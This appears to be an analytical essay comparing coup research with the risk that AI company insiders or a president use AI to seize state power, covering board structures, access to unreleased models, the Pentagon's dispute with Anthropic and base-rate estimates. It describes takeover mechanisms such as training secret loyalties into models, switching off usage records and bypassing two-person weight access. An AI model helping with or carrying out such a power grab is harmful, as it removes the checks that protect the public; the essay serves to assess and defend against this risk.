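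Resigning also does less for someone whose complaint is about the fate of the world than for someone who is underpaid. An engineer who thinks the company may kill everyone would still face that danger after leaving. Such a person might come to think that sabotage or a seizure of control was justified, much as officers in "guardian" coups believe they are rescuing the country. There is no sign that Coxon or Robinson thought this way, and both chose to speak publicly.

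The comparison between military and corporate grievances therefore mostly fails. Discontent is a poor sign of danger when people can leave, and the loudest critics of AI companies want those companies to have less power. An insider planning to misuse the company's AI would also have good reason to appear content.

### Do resignations help?

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an appeal called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. One argument for leaving is that it gets attention. Hopkins reports that Coxon's post had 104 million views within about a day. People who have left a company can also speak more freely than those who still depend on its pay. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Whatever the facts of that case, employees who want to raise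 an alarm may worry about how the company will treat them.

The argument for staying is that a company might lose the people most likely to refuse a wrongful order. Suppose a plot needs 20 employees. Two are committed objectors who each have a 50 per cent chance of reporting it, and the other 18 each have a 2 per cent chance. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports the plot is:

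0.98¹⁸ × 0.5² = 17%

If the two objectors resign and ordinary colleagues take their places, the chance rises to 0.98²⁰, or 67 per cent.

This exaggerates the loss, because plotters choose their accomplices and would avoid known objectors. An objector can interfere only from a position the plotters can't bypass, such as reviewing changes to a model's training or checking the logs of how staff use it. Coxon's departure may therefore have been a greater loss than Robinson's, because someone in pretraining might notice an attempt to give a model a secret loyalty, while someone writing a launch report sees mainly what others choose to pass on.

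Employees can also warn the public without leaving. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which is how to make AI systems do what people intend. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. This suggests that at least a senior researcher could criticise the company openly and keep his job.

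Coxon and Robinson were warning mainly about recklessness and loss of control, not about executives seizing power. Bengio's advice may be right for those dangers if public pressure slows the companies down. The case for staying is stronger when the danger is a seizure of power, at least for the few people whose consent a plotter would need. It gets stronger as AI replaces staff, because each remaining person makes up a larger share of those who could refuse.

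A mass threat to resign can achieve more than separate departures, as the 2023 letter showed, but organising one requires people to trust each other. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees, so most of the current staff probably joined after the letter. Rapid hiring could unintentionally weaken ties among staff, much as rotation does among officers.

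### The threat of dismissal

An officer who expects to lose his post has to act while he still commands his troops. This comparison does not hold for most employees of AI companies, who are in a much weaker position because the company can cancel their passwords in minutes. Nothing in the reports about the three researchers OpenAI dismissed suggests that they tried to retaliate.

The comparison with coups holds better for executives. Like General Musharraf in Pakistan, Altman won because his supporters could act together after he was dismissed, though Altman's supporters succeeded without weapons.

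The directors may also have had some reason to fear losing their own seats. According to press reports, Altman had tried to push Toner off the board a few weeks earlier over an academic paper in which she compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. The directors gave other reasons for removing him, so his attempt may have affected the timing more than the decision.

It would be more dangerous if a chief executive learned he was about to be dismissed while he still controlled very capable AI. He could copy the model, change whose instructions it follows or use it against the directors. A board can reduce this risk by acting without warning, as OpenAI's did, but then it can't explain the decision to staff beforehand. OpenAI's directors lost partly because they hadn't given staff that explanation. A board might do better to arrange in advance for someone other than the chief executive to control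 access to the models.

### Who controls the companies

In a personalist regime, one leader controls appointments, so rivals may see no way to remove him except by force. The closest counterpart at an AI company is a founder whom neither the board nor other shareholders can dismiss. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61 per cent of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, according to the company's proxy statements. He can replace any directors who oppose him.

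Anthropic plans to divide control between two bodies when it lists on the stock market. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. A second body, owned by seven of the founders, will have 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

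No founder can cast those votes alone. If most of the seven cannot agree, the votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore needs the support of three others, one of whom could be his sister Daniela, the company's president. The arrangement ends if the number of remaining founders stays below three for 90 days. If only three founders remained and only they could vote, two could decide.

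Altman has no comparable block of votes. Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation has appointed the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation's safety committee can also stop the release of a model. But when the new structure took effect, nearly the same people sat on the foundation's board and the company's, which makes the foundation a weaker check than it appears.

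| | Anthropic, once listed | OpenAI, since October 2025 | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The trust chooses most, and the founders normally decide the rest | The OpenAI Foundation | Shareholders, so in effect Zuckerberg |
| Founders' votes | 50.1%, held jointly by seven people | No controlling block | About 61%, held by one person |
| Who could dismiss the chief executive | The board | The board | The board, but Zuckerberg could replace it |

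These rights can change. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the state attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement so it could sell shares to the public more easily.

Voting rights are also an imperfect guide to personal power. In 2023 Altman had neither a majority of the votes nor the support of his board, but he still regained his job as chief executive. It would be better to ask who controls policy and appointments in practice, as Geddes did for dictatorships, than to count shares.

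The parallel with personalist regimes is only partial. Those regimes face a yearly risk of about 7 per cent that someone will try to overthrow the ruler. Zuckerberg's critics have little reason to use force because they can sell their shares or work elsewhere, and the figure also does not cover what he might do himself. One-person control is still dangerous because fewer people have the authority to stop a leader from misusing the company's AI.

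### When agreements about power break down

A dictator's allies threaten a coup because no court will enforce their agreement with him. At an AI company, directors and shareholders can sue, but a court can enforce only the rules, and a leader may be able to weaken a check on their power without breaking any.

Anthropic's board shows that formal and actual control can differ. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer, describes the board in early October 2026. The trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of the four had been empty since May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust therefore lacked the majority that the rules gave it, though nobody had taken that majority away and the trust could presumably restore it by filling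 the seat.

The trust's own powers are hard to judge from outside. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions, but the company has not disclosed the trust's operating rules. The public documents suggest a more indirect power. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees receive advance notice of certain major actions and can then try to influence the outcome through the directors they chose. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that, according to the filing, the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management.

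Fortune reports that a supermajority of investors can terminate the trust's control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as also allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. If he is right, a coalition like the one that restored Altman at OpenAI would have a formal way to win at Anthropic. Employees might use their votes to stop bad trustees from harming the company's mission, but they might also use them to shield a popular chief executive from good trustees.

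Outsiders can also mistake an old arrangement for a recent power grab. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic often calls a co-founder, is not among the seven who will control the founders' votes, which in a dictatorship might suggest a purge. But Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that Dario Amodei was already speaking of seven co-founders in 2024, and that the company says Mann's role has not changed.

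The parallel with broken power-sharing therefore partly holds. A company leader, like a dictator, can gain power in small steps that colleagues and outsiders struggle to interpret. The company leader's colleagues have lawful ways to resist, but they may notice too late for these to work.

### Succession

When a ruler has no agreed successor, the ruler's allies may seize power to stop a rival from getting it, as in Zimbabwe. Company executives have less to fear from losing such a contest, because they usually keep their wealth and freedom and can start a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI.

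Dictatorships with formal succession rules have had fewer coup attempts, and Anthropic has some succession rules too. Dina reports that each of its seven founders can name successors in a confidential, ranked list. Secrecy makes it harder for ambitious colleagues to win an heir's favor or for an heir to build a following. But people who fear what will happen to them when a founder leaves can't take reassurance from a list they can't see.

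The company has also planned for the end of the founders' special votes. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, explains that the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms. A new majority of shareholders couldn't replace the whole board at once, and the trust would still elect most directors.

At present, losing a job at an AI company is mostly unlike losing power in a dictatorship. The two would be more alike if whoever ran the company also controlled AI that could overpower a state. Rivals might then fear that whoever won control would never have to give it up, and that they themselves could not leave safely.

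### Divided teams and access to unreleased models

Rulers divide their armed forces so that one unit can resist another. AI companies also divide responsibility. Separate teams may train a model, test it and protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Anthropic said in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to its weights. Its board has a safety and risk committee, which KSL says had two members in October 2026.

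Unlike a presidential guard, a safety team has no weapons of its own. It works on the company's computers and usually answers to the same chief executive as the engineers it checks. It can raise an alarm or withhold approval, but an executive with enough authority may be able to overrule it or remove its access.

Dividing staff can also make a plot easier to hide. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had limited discussion of one unreleased model to employees it had admitted to the project. Such secrecy protects against spies, but it also leaves fewer people who might notice misuse. The parallel with divided military units is therefore partial at best. Dividing staff helps only if a second team can see what the first is doing and can stop it without the chief executive's permission.

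The number of people who could misuse an unreleased model is mostly unknown. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it, so insiders can have access to a model months before the public does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are not known to publish how many employees can use their unreleased models, or who can use versions that lack the usual refusals. A California law that took effect in 2026 requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of AI, but it does not require them to publish a list of internal users.

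Rules about weights are not enough, because someone can use a model without being able to copy it. Anthropic's 2025 policy also said that its protections for weights were not designed to stop sophisticated insiders. "loops" lists the transfer of a sufficiently capable model among the actions that Anthropic must report to its trust in advance, but an executive using the model inside the company would not be transferring it.

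An employee who can retrain the model or turn off the records is in a very different position from one who sends requests through a system that records them. The number of people who can do either without anyone else's help would therefore be a better measure of the risk than the total number of users.

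## Warning signs around AI developers: precedent, rivals, crisis and the state's response

Officers planning a coup also look beyond the army to earlier coups, the economy, the public mood and the likely foreign reaction. AI insiders would have similar factors to consider.

### Precedent and small breaches

Countries with a recent coup are more likely to have another, although lasting differences between countries may explain part of the pattern. There is no comparable record for AI, because nobody is known to have used a company's AI to seize power over a state. A first success could encourage others by showing that it can be done, but it could also prevent later attempts, since the winners might take over rival developers. After a failed attempt, governments would probably restrict access to the most capable models.

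Small breaches of a company's own rules might set a precedent too. Suppose a chief executive thinks the staff are equally likely to be watchful or compliant. Watchful staff object to a minor breach 60 per cent of the time, and compliant staff 10 per cent of the time. After three breaches without an objection, the chance that the staff are compliant is:

0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.4³) = 92%

But someone who says nothing about a late safety report might still refuse to help overthrow a government, so silence about small breaches is weak evidence of how people would respond to large ones.

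The breaches that matter most remove a check on who controls the models, such as switching off the usage records for one executive or letting one person open the weights when the rules require two. A missed deadline for a safety report may be a sign of carelessness, but it gives nobody new power, so the parallel with coups holds only in part. It is also only theoretical, because there is no data on whether unpunished breaches at AI companies lead to larger ones.

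### Racing and copying

AI developers routinely copy each other's products and research. Speeding up because a rival has done so is racing, which is different from copying a seizure of power. Imitation can't serve as a warning sign for now because there has been no seizure to copy.

After a first successful coup that relied on AI, imitation could matter more than it does among armies. Miller and colleagues suggested that coups rarely spread because officers learn little from a foreign coup about whether their own colleagues would join them. If AI had replaced most of the accomplices, plotters would worry less about colleagues and more about whether the method worked, and a success elsewhere would be some evidence that it did.

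Racing can still increase the danger by making insiders afraid of what a rival will do. With the usual payoffs, plotters need a two-thirds chance of success. Suppose they come to believe that a rival has a 60 per cent chance of taking power, an outcome they value at −15. The status quo is then worth −9 to them instead of 0, so they need only a 37 per cent chance of success. They might also sincerely regard their own seizure of power as self-defence.

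### A company short of money

Several studies associate recessions with more coup attempts, perhaps because people blame the government and soldiers fear for their pay. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Its loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge related to financing agreements.

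The company's commitments are a better sign of the pressure it is under. In the same filing, dated 2 November, it disclosed that it had committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion due within 12 months. A year of revenue at the third-quarter rate would be $68 billion, not quite enough to cover those payments, let alone salaries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue was still growing, but more slowly than before. Anthropic can meet its commitments if growth continues or investors keep lending.

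Even if the company ran out of money, it would be in a very different position from a state that cannot pay its army. Unpaid soldiers keep their guns and may have no other way to get what they are owed, whereas unpaid engineers can find other jobs. A company can also sell shares, renegotiate its contracts, merge with a rival or go bankrupt under court supervision. It needs a constant supply of computing power to run its models, so unpaid suppliers can greatly weaken it by cutting off that supply.

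The parallel with economic crisis therefore mostly fails for company insiders. Financial trouble is more likely to make a company cut back on safety testing, accept a powerful customer's terms or sell its models to a less careful owner. The older research applies more directly to officials, because a recession can still weaken a government and unsettle its army, whatever happens to AI companies.

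### Polarization and invitations to take power

In Egypt in 2013, many civilians welcomed the army because they feared their opponents more than military rule. The parallel with company insiders fails because no comparable movement has asked an AI company to govern a country, and a chief executive without an army or a party would have trouble acting on such a request.

It holds in part for elected leaders. In February 2026, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and said it would never dictate how the US military fights, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If voters come to see a company's limits on its AI as serving the other party, they may support a president who overrides those limits, even if they would have objected to an opponent doing the same. However, Trump's attack on one company is not evidence that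 many voters think this way.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Since the end of the Cold War, coup plotters have risked sanctions and suspended foreign aid. AI insiders who tried to seize power would mainly face their own government, which can cancel contracts, investigate companies and arrest people. In 2026 the US government used some of its powers against Anthropic, but it did so because the company refused to let the military use its AI without restrictions, not because of an attempt to seize power.

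Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous killing in war. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (now titled Secretary of War) told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept similar wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the appeals court's opinion, which gives these dates.

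The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. The government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

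Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in March and, in a later order, called the government's written justification "slim". The federal appeals court in Washington reviewed a parallel designation under another law. In April it refused to suspend that designation, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's needs during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

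On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

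The government's position has some merit. In a democracy, elected leaders, not company executives, are supposed to decide how the army fights. The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. During oral argument, one judge called Claude a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. An army that depends on a model it cannot inspect has to worry about whom that model will obey. One of the dangers Forethought describes is a company secretly controlling military AI.

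But "any lawful use" would leave the executive branch to decide what is lawful until a court rules otherwise, which could take months. The 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed on 2 September, three weeks before the appeals court ruled. If a president ordered an unlawful use of AI in a constitutional crisis, a ruling six months later would probably come too late. A supplier's refusal could take effect immediately, although it would also give an unelected company a veto over the government.

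The dispute shows that the state can be the party seeking unrestricted use of AI, and that a company may face severe consequences for refusing. Other developers might conclude that agreeing is safer. The dispute does not mean that the Pentagon was planning a self-coup.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands ran to 50 pages for each company and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

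On 26 October, the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the agency also demanded testimony from the company's executives. It said people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but did not name them. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. It had also told investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny, so it may see the investigation as partly a continuation of its dispute with the administration.

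The FTC's powers over unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers might help to prevent a coup, even though consumer protection is far removed from that purpose. If a company told customers that two people had to approve any access to its model weights, and investigators found that the chief executive could access them alone, the agency might be able to treat the claim as deceptive. It could then punish a small breach that removes a check on the chief executive's power.

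### Could the state respond in time?

Investigations take months, while the outcome of a coup is often clear within a day. The threat of prosecution or lost contracts could deter slow preparations for a seizure of power, such as training a secret loyalty into a model, because investigators might discover them while the state can still act. The same threat would have little effect on people who were about to win and expected to control the courts afterwards.

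Outside checks on models before release could work faster. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If inspectors could also see how a company uses its models internally, they might notice a plot before it was ready. But VandeHei compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime, and outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA checks models for hidden loyalties.

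The parallel with expected reaction therefore holds in part for company insiders, who have to fear a state with far more physical force than they have. It mostly fails for a president, because the Pentagon, the NSA and the FTC all belong to the executive branch, so courts, Congress and foreign governments would have to respond instead. Sanctions against coups have generally come from abroad, so the officers who seized power could not simply cancel them.

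### The cryptography discoveries of 2026

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, working separately, found weaknesses in some of the internet's encryption while testing unreleased models (Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI). This knowledge could have given the companies great power. Encryption keeps bank transfers, private messages and government networks secret, and anyone who could secretly break it might read officials' communications or forge their orders.

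The companies had not broken the encryption, but VandeHei reports that they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. They and Google, which was less involved, told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Private talks had begun in the summer. The government asked the companies to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

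VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had paused. The next day, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cited two anonymous sources who said all three companies had paused. One source said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November.

The public learned of the discoveries in stages. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers, but this attack was separate from the weaknesses it had reported privately. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive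 government networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later.

Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the companies and the government issued coordinated statements on 5 December to calm people down. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, and would move their own systems to the new encryption by mid-2027.

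Two competitors gave the government valuable knowledge that they could have tried to keep, and apparently stopped a promising line of research when asked. This is real evidence that company insiders do not always exploit a dangerous advantage.

However, they had good self-interested reasons to report the weaknesses. Their own systems depended on the same encryption. Each company also risked a rival finding and reporting the weaknesses first, which the separate discoveries suggest could easily have happened. And the findings offered no quick route to power, since a usable attack would have needed much more work. An insider who alone controlled a finished method, and expected nobody else to find it soon, would face a much stronger temptation.

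Selection is also a problem here, as it is with plots that never surface. The public knows about these discoveries because the companies reported them. The record would look the same if someone else had found a weakness and kept it secret, so we cannot infer from this episode how often insiders show restraint.

Competition also made the pause risky. One of Reuters' sources said it had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right and Chinese developers kept working, the pause used up almost two thirds of the lead in this field. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries.

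Restricting access also means fewer people have the dangerous knowledge. The NSA was considering rules that would let it see significant findings first and require researchers to hold US security clearances, which could bar some foreign cryptographers from their own work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government should make such decisions. The rules would make it harder for a company insider to misuse the findings, but they would give them first to an agency that breaks codes and answers to the president.

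## Whether coup statistics can yield a risk estimate for AI insiders

Some of the conditions that precede coups have partial counterparts at AI companies or in the governments around them. It would be useful to estimate a risk from these parallels, such as the chance that AI insiders will seize power over a state in the next ten years. Coup researchers have published estimates of how much slower economic growth raises a country's yearly coup risk, for example, but it would make no sense to apply them to a company whose revenue growth had slowed.

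An estimate of this kind only adjusts a base rate, and nobody knows the base rate for AI companies. The plotters in the data are mostly officers who use armed men to remove a head of government. An AI insider might be an executive who uses software, and the result might not look like a coup, in which case no list of coups would record it. Rose Hadshar, one of the Forethought researchers, told the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours that a few people could gain control through wealth and influence over information while elections carried on.

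The estimates are uncertain even for countries. Baker and colleagues caution that they have not identified which conditions cause coups. They also found that coup attempts became rarer over the decades, and that income, growth, democracy and the age of the regime did not fully explain the decline. If unmeasured changes can alter the risk in the countries studied, the estimates are a poor guide to organisations that were never in the data.

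### What a clean record is worth

Another approach is to count the years in which no insiders are known to have used a company's AI to seize a state. If eight companies have each developed frontier AI for five years, that makes 40 developer-years without a known case.

The statistician James Hanley described a simple way to interpret such a record in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a medical article, recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise think an operation is safe because it has not yet gone wrong. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of n years without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

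(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is close to 3/n, so Hanley called this the rule of three. For 40 developer-years, the rule gives 7.5 per cent a year.

The clean record cannot rule out an annual risk of 7.5 per cent per company, which is almost as high as the 7.8 per cent of country-years with coup activity in the Cline Center data that Baker and colleagues used. The record is therefore only weak evidence that an AI company is less dangerous than an average country in that data. With Powell and Thyne's base rate of 4 per cent, it is not even that, since 40 country-years picked at random would contain no coup attempt about one time in five. If each of the eight companies had a 7.5 per cent risk, there would be a 46 per cent chance of at least one seizure of power in any given year. Hardly anyone thinks the danger is that great, but ruling it out would take evidence beyond this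 record.

The rule also requires independent events and a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* explains. AI companies meet neither condition. They hire each other's staff, copy each other's methods and deal with the same governments, so 40 developer-years provide less information than 40 unrelated trials. Their models also keep improving, which changes the risk. If the risk at each company doubled every year, the same clean record would be consistent with a risk of about 18 per cent in the fifth year. If only years in which a company had AI able to replace soldiers and officials count, n may be zero, and the rule then gives no bound.

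To get a best guess rather than an upper bound, a statistician can start with a prior, meaning a belief about the risk before seeing the record, and update it using the record. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point out that priors meant to express no opinion can give conflicting results. With two common priors of this kind, the estimated yearly risk after 40 years without an event is 2.4 or 1.2 per cent. Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior based on everything already known.

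In this case the estimate would depend almost entirely on the prior. Someone who began with a risk of 5 per cent, as if they had seen one event in 20 years, would lower it to 1.7 per cent, while someone who began with 0.1 per cent, as if they had seen one event in 1,000 years, would hardly change it.

### Choosing a comparison

People often base a prior on a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one in question. The rates below are rough calculations.

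| Reference class | Yearly rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Self-coups | 0.7–1.2% per country | 83 cases on Zhu's list and 147 on Goldsmith's, in about 12,000 country-years |
| Successful coups in rich democracies | Below 0.2% per country | The rule of three, supposing that 25 countries went 60 years without one |
| Fights for control of an AI company | 2.5% per company | Only OpenAI's in 2023, in 40 developer-years |
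| Insider theft or sabotage | Unknown | Employers often keep cases quiet |

Self-coups are a much closer match for a president who uses AI to escape legal limits than for a company executive. They are also hard to count. Davidson told AXRP that Venezuela had been a healthy democracy for decades and was widely considered authoritarian by 2020, but that it is unclear when an executive coup took place. A list that includes only sudden moves may leave out slow cases like this, and AI could make such cases more common.

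Coups in rich democracies are a closer comparison, since several leading AI companies are American. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that mature democracies almost never have coups and rarely slide all the way into dictatorship. But AI might remove one safeguard, which is that soldiers and officials can refuse to take part. Models built on past coups have also failed to predict events in established democracies, including the assault on the US Capitol.

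Fights for corporate control involve the relevant people and technology. However, the winner gains control of a company rather than a country, and an executive willing to fight a board may not want to overthrow a government.

Theft and sabotage by trusted employees resemble the secret part of an AI-assisted plot, in which someone misuses privileged access without colleagues suspecting. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. If a secret loyalty in an AI model could stay hidden for a similar time, five years without a detected case would be weak evidence that none existed. The comparison is limited, though, because a coup plotter must also take control openly and keep it, which a spy passing on documents doesn't have to do.

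The estimate depends heavily on the choice among these classes. Over ten years, a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent becomes 2 per cent, 1.2 per cent becomes 11 per cent, and the Cline Center's 7.8 per cent becomes 56 per cent. The choice of unit matters as much. If the 1.2 per cent applied separately to each of eight companies instead of to one country, the ten-year risk across all eight would be 62 per cent instead of 11.

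Freitas Groff (2023) had the same difficulty in *AI Reference Classes* when estimating a related quantity, the share of humanity's resources that advanced AI itself would come to control. Different reference classes produced estimates from 5 to 60 per cent. Freitas Groff called the exercise rough and dependent on subjective judgment.

### Published estimates

Davidson has given the most direct estimate, in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025). He guessed that the United States has about a 10 per cent chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years. Based only on existing political trends, without AI, he put the risk of a coup at about 2 per cent.

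These figures work out at about 0.35 and 0.07 per cent a year. Davidson's starting point is therefore far below the worldwide base rate and close to the record of rich democracies. It is also far below Ward and Beger's estimate of about 2 per cent for the United States in 2017, although their forecast included failed attempts.

Davidson based the increase from 2 to 10 per cent on his view of AI and American politics, not on coup data. He expects AI to keep improving quickly, perhaps faster than before. He also thinks the government has little interest in regulating AI companies, and that Congress and the courts are doing a poor job of restraining the president.

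Davidson did not give a number when asked about the risk over the next five years. He said he would see no risk in that period if AI could not speed up AI research. But he could not rule out that AI would automate AI research within three years, a few people would control superintelligent systems a year later, and a seizure of power would follow a year after that.

Scott Alexander makes the sceptical case in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He argues that a chief executive would need help from members of the alignment team and from security staff who ought to notice unauthorised changes to a model. He compares this to a hospital chief asking doctors to kill political enemies through deliberate medical errors, and calls such conspiracies "rare and difficult". He finds a plot by government officials scarier, but thinks the American public would have many chances to discover and stop it.

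*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on how companies use AI internally, starts from the opposite assumption. In its scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to a new system, and the government knows too little about its use to intervene. The disagreement is mainly about how many people would still have to cooperate or look away. Coup statistics cannot settle that, but inspecting a company's access controls could help.

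Other surveys give larger numbers for broader questions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in three rounds about 24 AI risks. On average, the experts put the chance of the centralisation of power causing catastrophic harm within five years at more than 10 per cent, even with practical countermeasures. But the survey counted losses of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, so the harm could come from a monopoly rather than a coup. The experts also gave each of the 24 risks a more than 5 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of beliefs, not as calibrated frequencies.

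Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports expert forecasts of how many of eight large democracies, including the United States, India and Germany, will become authoritarian by 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25 per cent chance that at least two will, and a 5 per cent chance that at least three will. These forecasts are about what would result if each country had an independent 12 per cent chance, or roughly 0.9 per cent a year. That annual rate happens to be within the range for self-coups. But the experts were forecasting a country's score on a democracy index, which can fall without a coup, and they mostly had surveillance, censorship and repression in mind.

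Some figures that look like estimates of coup risk measure something else. In a CFR survey of 350 experts, 75 per cent expected companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over the state by 2035. The 75 per cent is a share of respondents, not a probability, and leverage can mean successful lobbying. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 59 people gave a 6 per cent chance of "yes" to the question *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024). AGI is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. But a company would not need its own army to seize power if it secretly controlled the AI in someone else's.

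### A checklist or a probability

Coup research can also provide a checklist of mechanisms to look for, without any claim about how often they lead to a seizure of power. People can check many of the items now, even if nobody knows the base rate. For example, a board can find out whether one person acting alone can switch off the usage records.

Past coups also help in choosing better questions. According to 80,000 Hours, which cites De Bruin's book, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and only ten carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. Plots this small succeeded because others did not stop them. Anyone assessing the risk should therefore ask who could intervene and whether they would find out in time, as well as how many people a plotter needs.

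Davidson's warning signs include a widening gap between the leading AI company and the rest, and the automation of government and military work without firm safeguards against illegal orders. He would also watch whether Congress and the courts can see how companies and the president use dangerous capabilities. Most of these signs come from his account of how an AI-enabled coup would work, and coup datasets contain no comparable measures.

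The main weakness of a checklist is that it doesn't weight the warning signs. If a harmless company has a 20 per cent chance of showing each of 12 independent warning signs, it has a 93 per cent chance of showing at least one. Even among countries, well-known predictors such as poverty and dictatorship failed when researchers tested them alongside dozens of others. A list based on past coups could also distract people from methods that nobody has tried.

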